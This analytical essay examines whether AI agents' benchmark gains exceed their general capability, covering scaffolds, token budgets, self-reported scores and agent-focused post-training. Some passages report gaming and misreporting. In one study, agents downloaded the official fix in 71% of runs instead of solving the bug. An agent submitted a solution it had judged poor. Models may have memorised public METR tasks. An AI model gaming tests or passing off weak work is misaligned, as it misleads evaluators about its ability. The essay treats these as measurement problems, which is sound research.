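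If the explanation Burnham leans toward is right, an agentic residual should follow developers' priorities and could shrink when those priorities change. Claude's mathematics scores may reflect such a change. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that Claude models had usually scored lower on mathematics than their general index, but that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of it. Both models kept their software surplus as their mathematics improved, though they might have lost it if the two skills had competed for a fixed budget.

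### What a steady Claude surplus can hide

A steady surplus in one model family, such as Claude's in software, could have hidden a trend in the comparison between time horizons and the general index, even though the surplus is not itself a trend. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose 3.8 points per doubling of the horizon. Because these models come from different developers, part of the gain in horizon may reflect the change of developer instead of the date. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a surplus of three points, worth about 0.75 doublings, removing it would raise the figure to 4.7 points per doubling.

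The later comparison, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, stays within one model family and gives 3.6. A fall from 4.7 to 3.6 would be a clearer sign of a growing residual than the uncorrected fall from 3.8 to 3.6. It would still not be conclusive, because the uncertainty in GPT-4's index value alone means the corrected figure of 4.7 could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.3.

It is also unclear whether the surplus has been steady. Epoch's software index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its two anchors, has no surplus. Suppose every Claude is three points better at software than its general index suggests, and other developers' models have no surplus. After the rescaling, a later Claude with a general index of 164 gets a software score of 170 instead of 167. A constant surplus of three points would therefore look like one that grows from zero to six.

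By the same logic, a surplus that looks constant in Epoch's figures could be shrinking. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a true surplus of three points, the +3 that Epoch reports for Claude Fable 5.1 would correspond to a true surplus of about half a point.

### A model with an agentic axis

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis model treats agentic ability as one of four abilities that can all rise together, so it can register a steady rise that principal component analysis would remove. It predicts scores with this formula:

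expected score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θs are a test-taker's abilities, and each a is the benchmark's loading on one of them. The floor, g, is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. The difficulty, d, sets how high the weighted sum of abilities must be for a score halfway between g and 1.

The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That is questionable for agent work, since knowing a lot of chemistry doesn't help a model that can't operate the program it needs to use. The researchers also tried a version that requires all the abilities at once, but repeated runs failed to converge on an answer.

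The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it almost exclusively. For the agentic axis, these include SWE-Bench Pro, a test of larger software tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The other axes cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests.

The researchers compared versions of the model by withholding some scores and measuring the log probability each version assigned to them. The version with four axes did better than the version with one by about 1,000 units, with a standard error of 33. This is strong evidence for more than one ability, but not specifically for an agentic one. The data include groups of people, who find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, and AI models, many of which show the opposite pattern. A single axis cannot fit both patterns, so much of the improvement may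 come from this difference rather than from anything to do with agents.

In late August 2026, the researchers wrote that the best models' agentic ability seemed to be accelerating with the latest releases. They did not say this of any other axis. No other factor analysis comes as close to reporting a rising agentic residual.

The published results cannot be used to compare slopes, because each axis has its own unit. Human performance could in principle link the axes. The researchers expected the best models to match a skilled generalist on the agentic axis in summer 2026 and to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On the puzzle axis, the best models were already at about the generalist's level and were expected to reach a single expert's level by spring 2027. But the steps between human groups need not be equally large on different axes, and the steps on the agentic axis are based on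 only a handful of measurements. In four of the ten runs, the human groups scored an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis, which would make the expected dates considerably earlier.

Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from the assumption that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before, and by more after a longer gap. By itself this assumption favours steady growth, but it has the most effect on estimates for models with few agent scores. If estimates for older models depend on it more than those for newer ones, the trend would bend upwards wherever the estimates shift from the assumed pace to faster measured progress.

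Good evidence also supports the assumption. Adding it improved predictions of held-out scores by about 109 units, while assuming an order among the human groups made almost no difference. The assumption therefore describes model families reasonably well in general, but it is not enough to confirm the agentic ability of a particular model with hardly any agent scores.

The way the researchers drew the frontier may matter more for the newest models. They usually excluded models whose ability estimates had a standard error above 0.33, but kept selected frontier releases. For each plausible set of abilities, they then took the highest value reached so far. Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to give too high a result. If four models are equally able and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.33, the highest estimate will be about 0.34 too high on average. A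 cluster of recent releases with few agent scores could therefore bend the frontier upwards.

### Is the general factor weakening?

If agent work were separating from other abilities, the general factor might explain less of the variation among newer models. David Krakauer looked for this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programming tasks. The leading component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released over the following six months.

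Krakauer also removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations from that line. The leading component then explained 77% of the variation across 19 models, down from 90%. The general factor therefore does not just reflect newer models being better at everything.

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, including training aimed at code and tool use. But easier tests could have the same effect. As more models approach the top score, the real differences between them shrink and random error makes up more of the variation. Samples of seven models are also small enough for chance to matter.

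The evidence from reasoning models is weaker still. On a set of four tests, the leading component's share of the variance fell to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, but only four of those models had all the scores. Four models allow at most three components, so each component would average 33% even if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer found no statistically significant second factor in any period with enough data to test for one.

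These analyses included no agent benchmarks. Adding some would still not reveal a general rise in agent ability, because correlations within a period depend only on differences between the models in it. If every model released in 2025 had scored ten points higher on every agent benchmark, the correlations among those models would have been the same.

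## How much of the residual trend comes from scaffolding?

Scaffolding probably accounts for little of the growth in agent scores since 2024. In the few direct tests, models solved barely more tasks with newer scaffolds than with older ones, and changing METR's evaluation software altered the growth in time horizons by about half a doubling out of five. But any residual trend is also small, so an effect of that size could create or hide one.

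### When a scaffold can change the trend

An agent's time horizon, counted in doublings, has three parts:

log₂(horizon) = M + S + I

M is the model's own ability, S is the benefit the scaffold gives every model, and I is the extra gain or loss from how well this model suits this scaffold.

Scaffolding can add to the residual trend only if scaffolds improve over time or help newer models more. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 10 minutes in a basic scaffold and a new model has one of 40. A better scaffold that doubles both horizons, to 20 and 80 minutes, leaves the growth at two doublings. The growth becomes three doublings if the tester runs the old model in the basic scaffold and the new model in the better one, or if the better scaffold helps only the new model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to rankings. When all models run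 in the same scaffold, any benefit they share cancels out, but differences in how well they suit the scaffold remain.

A rise measured in one fixed scaffold cannot come from better scaffolds, because S stays the same. It could still come from I, for example if developers train newer models to work in that kind of scaffold.

### The same tasks in two evaluation systems

METR built its first evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026 it moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The two systems prompt and run agents slightly differently, so METR tested five models on its old tasks under both systems.

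| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Vivaria's advantage (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | −0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.1 |

From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times in Vivaria and 5.5 times in Inspect. The difference of half a doubling equals about two index points at four points per doubling, or less than two months of progress at the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026.

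The confidence intervals are much wider than this gap. In Vivaria, the interval for GPT-4o runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes, a range of 3.6 doublings. Much of that width comes from METR's choice of tasks, which was the same in both evaluation systems, so METR also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference.

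The extra growth in Inspect comes entirely from GPT-4o's lower starting point. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew slightly more in Vivaria (2.4 doublings, compared with 2.2 in Inspect). When METR reran three of the models on its newer task collection, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, a smaller gap than before. These results give little reason to think that Inspect favours newer models in general.

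The change of software does affect the comparison between time horizons and the general index. METR measured the original GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in Vivaria, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model, but measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in Inspect. If GPT-4's horizon had fallen as much in Inspect as GPT-4o's did, it would have been 2.3 to 2.9 minutes. The index would then have risen 3.3 to 3.6 points per doubling of the time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead of 3.8. The figure for the later period is 3.6, so the slight fall that hinted at a growing residual would disappear or reverse.

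### Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most models in one of two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, have much more elaborate prompts, and each company has optimized its product for its own models.

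METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a test of whether these products lengthen the time horizon. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier runs in ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

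One likely reason is that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The test does not rule out a moderate effect. METR describes its connection to the two products as rough, and it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for the Codex scaffold. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon, but even one doubling equals about four index points, which is more than the gaps between closely matched models in 2025.

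An April 2026 forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR's chart had understated the performance of the best agents since Claude Code and Codex came out in May 2025. It attributed much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to scaffolds. The post was corrected after a commenter pointed out that it had overlooked METR's test, but it still called the result surprising. Another commenter noted that Terminal-Bench scores vary considerably between scaffolds.

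The objection may still hold for work in which a person steers the agent, but it can't explain the rise in METR's figures. If METR's scaffolds hold newer models back, agent performance has grown faster than METR's horizons, and the published figures understate any residual trend.

METR's choice of scaffold could also slightly exaggerate growth. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, and METR uses the better scaffold for each model's main estimate. If METR tried only one scaffold on older models, picking the better of two noisy results for newer ones adds a little to the trend.

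### Have scaffolds improved?

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested scaffold progress directly in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by keeping the model fixed. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a scaffold for Alibaba's Qwen models, with the same open model on 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task twice per release.

The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (rank correlation of 0.21 with release order, p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases had the highest share, 39%. Tokens used per task rose by more than 70%, partly because the prompts got longer and partly because the agent took more turns. With so few tasks, the study could have missed a gain of a few points. It also covers only one scaffold over a few months, and a stronger model might have made better use of the new features.

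Liu and Han (2026) tested this last possibility with a much stronger model in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of 45 hard SWE-bench tasks in a current release of Claude Code. The result stayed within one task of that when they used a release from a year earlier, or when they removed the file-editing tools or the command line. A year of work on one of the most popular scaffolds made almost no difference to these scores. Larger gains may have come earlier, when developers first gave models reliable tools, but neither study covers that period.

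### Models crossed with scaffolds

Crossed experiments, which run several models in several scaffolds, show how much of the difference in scores comes from each. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a neutral scaffold, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between best and worst was 45 percentage points for models and 9 for scaffolds. Since variance depends on the square of the spread, scaffolds would account for very roughly 5% of the combined variance from models and scaffolds. This share depends on which models and scaffolds are tested, and the project deliberately included weak models such as GPT-5 nano, which widened the gap between models.

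Liu and Han report a similar pattern in Agents' Last Exam, another 2026 benchmark. Scores for twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points, while scores for one model in five scaffolds spanned 4.9. But most of those scores come from single runs, and an agent's score can change by several points by chance alone.

For this reason, Liu and Han compared scaffold changes with plain reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers only a command line. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

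Some studies find far larger effects. Liu and Han cite one in which the same model's scores differed by up to 27.4 points across five scaffolds. But in that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Such large gaps can reflect how well the testers connected a scaffold to the benchmark more than how well the scaffold was designed.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that most of its benchmarks use task-specific scaffolds, with a general-purpose scaffold added on three of them. When Hardy and colleagues split the variation in the leaderboard's results by source, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds contributed more to overall scores. The results cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, but most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, too few to measure the differences among scaffolds precisely.

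Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks are under two scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test. The second estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.58). Still, scaffolds may matter more for browsing than for programming, and most other crossed experiments test programming.

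A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks (31%). Chance explains some of this disagreement, but the rate is well above the 13% that Liu and Han saw between reruns on their own tasks.

### Do newer models gain more from scaffolds?

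Experiments that run several models in several scaffolds often find that a scaffold works well with one model but not another. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work and found that neither scaffold was consistently better.

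These mismatches create a trend only if they favour newer models on average. A developer's own scaffold is the most plausible source of such an advantage, but *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested two models on 80 programming tasks and found that neither did clearly better with its developer's scaffold than with a neutral one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the scaffold that scored higher on repository tasks scored lower on programming contests.

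Few experiments include models from different generations. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks. Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% and GPT-4o 67% in a scaffold built around tool calls, compared with 53% and 40% in a ReAct scaffold. Sonnet 4.6 therefore led by one task in the first scaffold and two in the second. Its score changed by two tasks in a rerun, so the difference in its lead is not evidence by itself. The difference is consistent with METR's result for GPT-4o, which also lost more than newer models did in the less favourable software.

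Better scaffolds might help older models most, because early models had small context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and were prone to repeating failed actions. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Sydney Lewis, 2026) tested a scaffold that addresses both problems. It shortens old tool results as the context window fills up, and steps in when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, this raised the number of bugs fixed from 43 to 72 out of 169. If older models do benefit most, testing every model in today's scaffolds would make growth look slower.

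However, percentage points can hide a benefit to strong models. On Liu and Han's larger task set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. It therefore failed 29% less often in Claude Code, which would substantially lengthen a time horizon. The lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not appear on the 45 hard tasks.

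A decisive experiment would run models from 2023 to 2026 in scaffolds from each of those years. Comparing the gains of the new and old models would then measure the change in I directly.

### Token and time budgets

Scaffolds also limit how many tokens, steps or hours an agent may use. Of all the test settings, these budgets have the best evidence of favouring newer models. AISI found that many older models stopped improving early when given more tokens, because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. In tests with the security company Irregular, models released since about November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks.

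The pattern seems to extend beyond cybersecurity. AISI later varied the computing budget on seven benchmarks, and The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that success rates rose by up to 25% with larger budgets. Newer models gained more than older ones. AISI concludes that raising the budget caps changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

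Giving newer models a larger token budget exaggerates growth only if the older models would also have done better with it. Suppose an old model reaches a 30-minute horizon with one million tokens and gains nothing from more, while a new model reaches two hours with one million and eight hours with 16 million. Growth is then two doublings under a fixed cap of one million tokens and four under a fixed cap of 16 million. A tester who raises the cap between the two models also finds four, because the old model's horizon is 30 minutes under either cap.

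In that case, the extra growth comes from the model, although it appears only with a generous budget. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes a possible mechanism, in which some recent models keep improving when given more computing power than they ever used on a single task in training. At equal cost, though, the new model in this example is only two doublings ahead, so a residual trend can appear at a generous budget but not at a fixed price.

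METR's token budgets do not seem to have distorted its results up to late 2025. It gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. When it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon hardly changed. Models released since then are the most likely to benefit from larger budgets, so repeating the check on them would be more informative.

Time limits made less difference in Liu and Han's tests. Some OpenCode runs with Qwen3.8-27B timed out. A longer limit removed every timeout but changed the number of solved tasks by only one.

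### Scores that developers report themselves

Developers usually report agent scores from a setup of their own choosing. If the scaffold adds s points of effective capability on a benchmark, the ECI formula becomes

predicted score = σ(α[C + s − D])

The score depends only on the sum C + s, so an index that records one score per model cannot separate C from s. Suppose a developer's first model has a true capability of 150 and a scaffold that adds three points on agent benchmarks, while its next model has a true capability of 160 and a scaffold that adds six. The models then score 153 and 166 on agent benchmarks, a gain of 13 points instead of 10. If agent benchmarks carry a quarter of the weight in the index, the extra three points raise the index by 0.75 and the agentic residual by 2.25. If both scaffolds had added three points, the residual would not have changed.

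Published scores show that effects of this size are possible. Liu and Han cite a public terminal benchmark on which the same model scores 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. Near the middle of the scale, that gap corresponds to about three ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about one on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's. The effect was far larger with OpenAI's adapter for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

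Other settings can matter as much as the scaffold's design. Liu and Han initially let agents use the web, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. A developer that allowed web access could report a higher score without any improvement in the model or the scaffold.

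A change in who runs the tests can also produce a trend. If outside testers supplied most scores for older models and developers supply most scores for newer ones, the average s may rise even though no scaffold has improved. METR's time horizons largely avoid this problem because METR runs the models itself. If a residual appears in developers' scores but not in METR's, that is a reason to suspect the test setup.

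## How much comes from post-training aimed at agents?

Training aimed at agents can raise a model's agent scores without raising its general capability. In the clearest published case, the gain is about four index points, which is larger than most gaps between closely matched models in 2025. But that case involves a specialized coding model tested by its own developer, and the developer's next flagship improved much more broadly. The evidence does not show how much such training adds to the trend across all models.

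### How the training works

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models. The model acts in an environment, such as an isolated computer, a search engine or a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and an update to the model makes successful behaviour more likely. On a bug-fixing task, for example, the verifier can run the project's tests.

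A common method for turning scores into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves some of the time and a reliable way to check the results.

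The reward depends only on how the attempt ends. If an agent makes a mistake at the third step, fixes it at the fifth and finishes the task, the update reinforces the whole sequence, including the mistake. This kind of training could therefore make agents better at finishing tasks without making each decision better.

If this training explains the residual, agent scores should rise much more than scores on science or general knowledge, and they should rise most on tasks where a computer can check success. The largest K2-Horizon model fits that pattern. It ranks first or second among five open models on most agent and coding benchmarks, and it beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, whose general index is 158.9, on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use. Its main weakness is expert-level science. However, the team also used reinforcement learning to train it on scientific reasoning, so the weakness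 may have another cause, and scores from a single date cannot show what the training changed.

### One model before and after

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before and after agent training with GRPO. The comparison used four interactive benchmarks: multi-turn programming (DeepCoder-MT), function calling, database queries, and a grid game called FrozenLake.

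With enough turns, the trained model completed more tasks than the original model, even when both had many attempts at each task. Agent training therefore seems to do more than make existing solutions more frequent. Earlier studies of reinforcement learning on single answers had suggested that training did only that, because the original model caught up when it had enough attempts.

Zhu and colleagues then started both versions from the same points partway through a task and compared their next actions. In FrozenLake they could calculate the exact value of every move, and in DeepCoder-MT they could test the code from each step. They also inserted errors to see how each version handled them.

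| Result | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations just after an error in which it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success rate after an error, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success rate after an error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was much better at recovering from errors but no better at ordinary single steps, and its advantage grew later in a task. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 while the average reward for single steps fell by 0.097. Writing code for one step resembles an ordinary coding question, so a general index built from short questions would probably have missed the improvement, which would then show up as an agentic residual.

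A simple model of compounding errors gives a rough estimate of the effect on the time horizon. In this model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the share of errors that an agent fails to repair. If every failure after an inserted error counts as an unrepaired error, that share fell from 77.1% to 61.5% in DeepCoder-MT and from 61.4% to 48.7% in FrozenLake. Each reduction is about a fifth, which would lengthen the horizon by about a quarter. That is about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 index points at four points per doubling. The slight decline in single-step quality would offset some of this gain.

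Results from a model with 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about frontier models, and none of the four benchmarks tests whether knowledge or mathematics changed. The gain also depended on how many turns the model was allowed. When Zhu and colleagues set a tight limit, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. The same model could therefore show an agentic residual only on benchmarks with a generous limit. Varying the limit during training improved results at all limits, so this weakness comes partly from the training setup.

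### Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2.7 Code

Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI allow a similar comparison at a much larger scale. Kimi K2.7 Code came out in June 2026, less than eight weeks after Kimi K2.6. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a copy of the model card, Moonshot built the newer model on K2.6 and kept its trillion-parameter architecture. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) reports scores for both models on six tests, and Epoch AI gives their general index scores.

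| Test | What it tests | K2.6 | K2.7 Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code Bench v2 | Realistic software tasks | 50.9 | 62.0 | +11.1 |
| Program Bench | Recreating a program without its source code | 48.3 | 53.6 | +5.3 |
| MLS Bench Lite | Inventing machine-learning methods | 26.7 | 35.1 | +8.4 |
| Kimi Claw 24/7 Bench | Multi-day professional work | 42.9 | 46.9 | +4.0 |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | 69.4 | 76.0 | +6.6 |
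| MCPMark Verified | Using tools such as GitHub and Notion | 72.8 | 81.1 | +8.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability | 151.0 | 150.5 | −0.5 |

The six test scores rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points while the general index barely moved. Comparison with a stronger model can convert that gain into index points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 7.7 points higher than K2.6 on the general index and an average of 14.6 percentage points higher on the six tests. The new Kimi model closed half of the gap on the tests, which is equivalent to about four index points. Using Claude Opus 4.8 for the comparison also gives about four. Both estimates assume that the stronger model's agent scores match its general capability, but their agreement is reassuring.

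Four points would correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. The true gain could well be smaller, because Moonshot AI chose the tests and created two of them. It also ran both Kimi models mostly in its own scaffold, Kimi Code CLI. If it trained the newer model to work in that scaffold, part of the gain might disappear in another one.

The change in general capability is also uncertain. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Moonshot did not rerun its usual mathematics, science and knowledge tests on K2.7 Code. LLMBase's *K2.7 Code* lists a GPQA Diamond score of 89.6% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the model is still strong at graduate-level science. But a small loss would be hard to detect, and the index values are uncertain enough to allow a real change of about two points either way.

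Even a reliable gain of four points would not by itself establish a trend, because K2.7 Code is a specialist model. Moonshot recommends K2.6 for writing, analysis and conversation. Comparing the two models shows that a developer can push agent skills ahead of general capability, as Claude's profile also suggests, but not that developers do this more with each generation of their main models.

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, improved more evenly. Its general index is 157.3, more than six points above K2.6. K3 also gained 13 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and its accuracy on a knowledge test rose from 33% to 46% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But K3 is a new generation, so these gains may come from any stage of training.

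### Other pairs of related models

Epoch's data include a few other pairs in which one model has had more specialized training than the other.

| First model | Second model | Focus of the second model | Change in general index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | Reasoning | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Coding agents | +2.9 |
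| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.7 Code | Coding agents | −0.5 |

OpenAI's Codex pair looks different from the Kimi pair. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 2.9 points higher on the general index than GPT-5.2, which came out eight weeks earlier. Epoch's trend line rises by 2.2 points over the same period, so the coding model gained general capability at about the normal pace. However, the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap, and they may not share a base model. GPT-5.3 Codex is also the only Codex model in Epoch's table. Without agent scores for both models from the same setup, the pair shows only that a focus on coding need not reduce general capability.

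Several other families seem to offer similar comparisons, though a minor version number does not guarantee that only post-training changed. Moonshot, for example, continued pre-training on about 15 trillion additional tokens for Kimi K2.5, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 5.9 index points between its April and August 2026 versions, and GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained 5.8 between GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June.

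### The case for broad transfer

The reasoning pairs are the best evidence that post-training can raise general capability. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, and the two Qwen models are versions of one 235-billion-parameter model. In each pair, the reasoning version scores about six points higher, and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap.

If agent training had the same effect, it would raise the general index along with time horizons, and little of the gain would show up in the residual. That would fit the break in both trends when reasoning models arrived. But the two reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so some of their lead comes from using more computation. The index also contains many mathematics and coding tests, which resemble the material developers use for reinforcement learning.

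*K2-Horizon* provides a more direct example of transfer from mathematics to coding. For two of its smaller models, the team started coding training from a copy already trained on mathematics, which worked better than starting from a copy without that training.

The training of the largest K2-Horizon model suggests that practice in one skill doesn't fully carry over to others. The team trained four separate copies for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and a fifth for following instructions while declining questions it cannot answer. It would have had less reason to train separate copies if practice in tool use carried over fully to search. The team then merged the copies by combining their weights and kept most of each copy's gains. Agent skills and scientific reasoning can therefore improve together in one model even if neither helps the other, as in the contingent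 explanation of the general factor.

Progress did not accelerate on the coding benchmark WeirdML, which is another sign that recent training may not help with every kind of coding.

### Agent skill before post-training

If agent skill came mainly from post-training, it should be hard to tell from a base model (a model before post-training) how good an agent it will become. *APTBench* found a weak link between the general scores of base models and the agent scores of their finished versions, which seems to fit. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test MMLU ended up 30 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations between general and agent tests were negative.

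The sample is too small and too uniform to support firm conclusions. It has only 12 models, with scores taken from developers' public reports, and some scores are missing. The researchers tried to use results from a single scaffold on each agent benchmark but could not always do so. The narrow range of general scores also weakens any correlation. If the true correlation were 0.8 across a wide range of models, but the sampled models were only a third as spread out on the general test, the expected correlation in the sample would be about 0.4. With 12 models, the observed value could easily be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. The many negative correlations add little evidence because they all come from the same 12 models.

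A second experiment suggests that some agent skill develops before post-training. APTBench turns recordings of agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer, such as choosing the next step in a half-finished bug fix. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The paper attributes much of the difference between base models of similar size to training data that suits agent work. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B averaged 24.3%. But the comparison does not control for general capability, which could also explain the gap.

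Developers add some agent data before post-training. The K2 Team includes recordings of agents at work as soon as it starts extending the model's context window, between pre-training and post-training. A comparison that begins with post-training therefore misses part of the effect of training aimed at agents.

### Could developers train towards METR's tasks?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could lengthen their models' time horizons, perhaps without meaning to, by training them on the right kinds of task. METR has published a description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its tasks that are between one minute and 16 hours long. Many of those that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects. A developer could write similar tasks or buy them from a data company.

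Developers have commercial reasons to train on this kind of work, so the post does not accuse them of targeting METR's chart. It says OpenAI has openly named such skills as targets for its Codex models. It also points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks but none of those lasting two to four hours. METR had only six tasks in that longer range, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, Anthropic's training choices directly affected the model's time horizon.

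Succeeding on a few more tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon. A commenter on the post gives success rates across all of METR's tasks of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks was about twice as long as GPT-5's. At that rate, another 2.5 percentage points would add half a doubling, or two index points. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that would take only about four more successes.

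A METR employee replied that many different curves produce the same exponential trend, so the choice of curve does not create it. The post's author largely accepted this, but still saw a risk in the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities.

Training towards the tasks can mean memorizing solutions or practising on similar tasks. A model that had memorized solutions should do much better on public tasks than on private ones of the same length and difficulty, and worse when testers change the details. Claude Opus 4.6's reliance on public tasks is consistent with memorization, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. A model trained on similar tasks should do better on cybersecurity and machine learning than its general capability predicts, with a smaller advantage on unfamiliar kinds of work.

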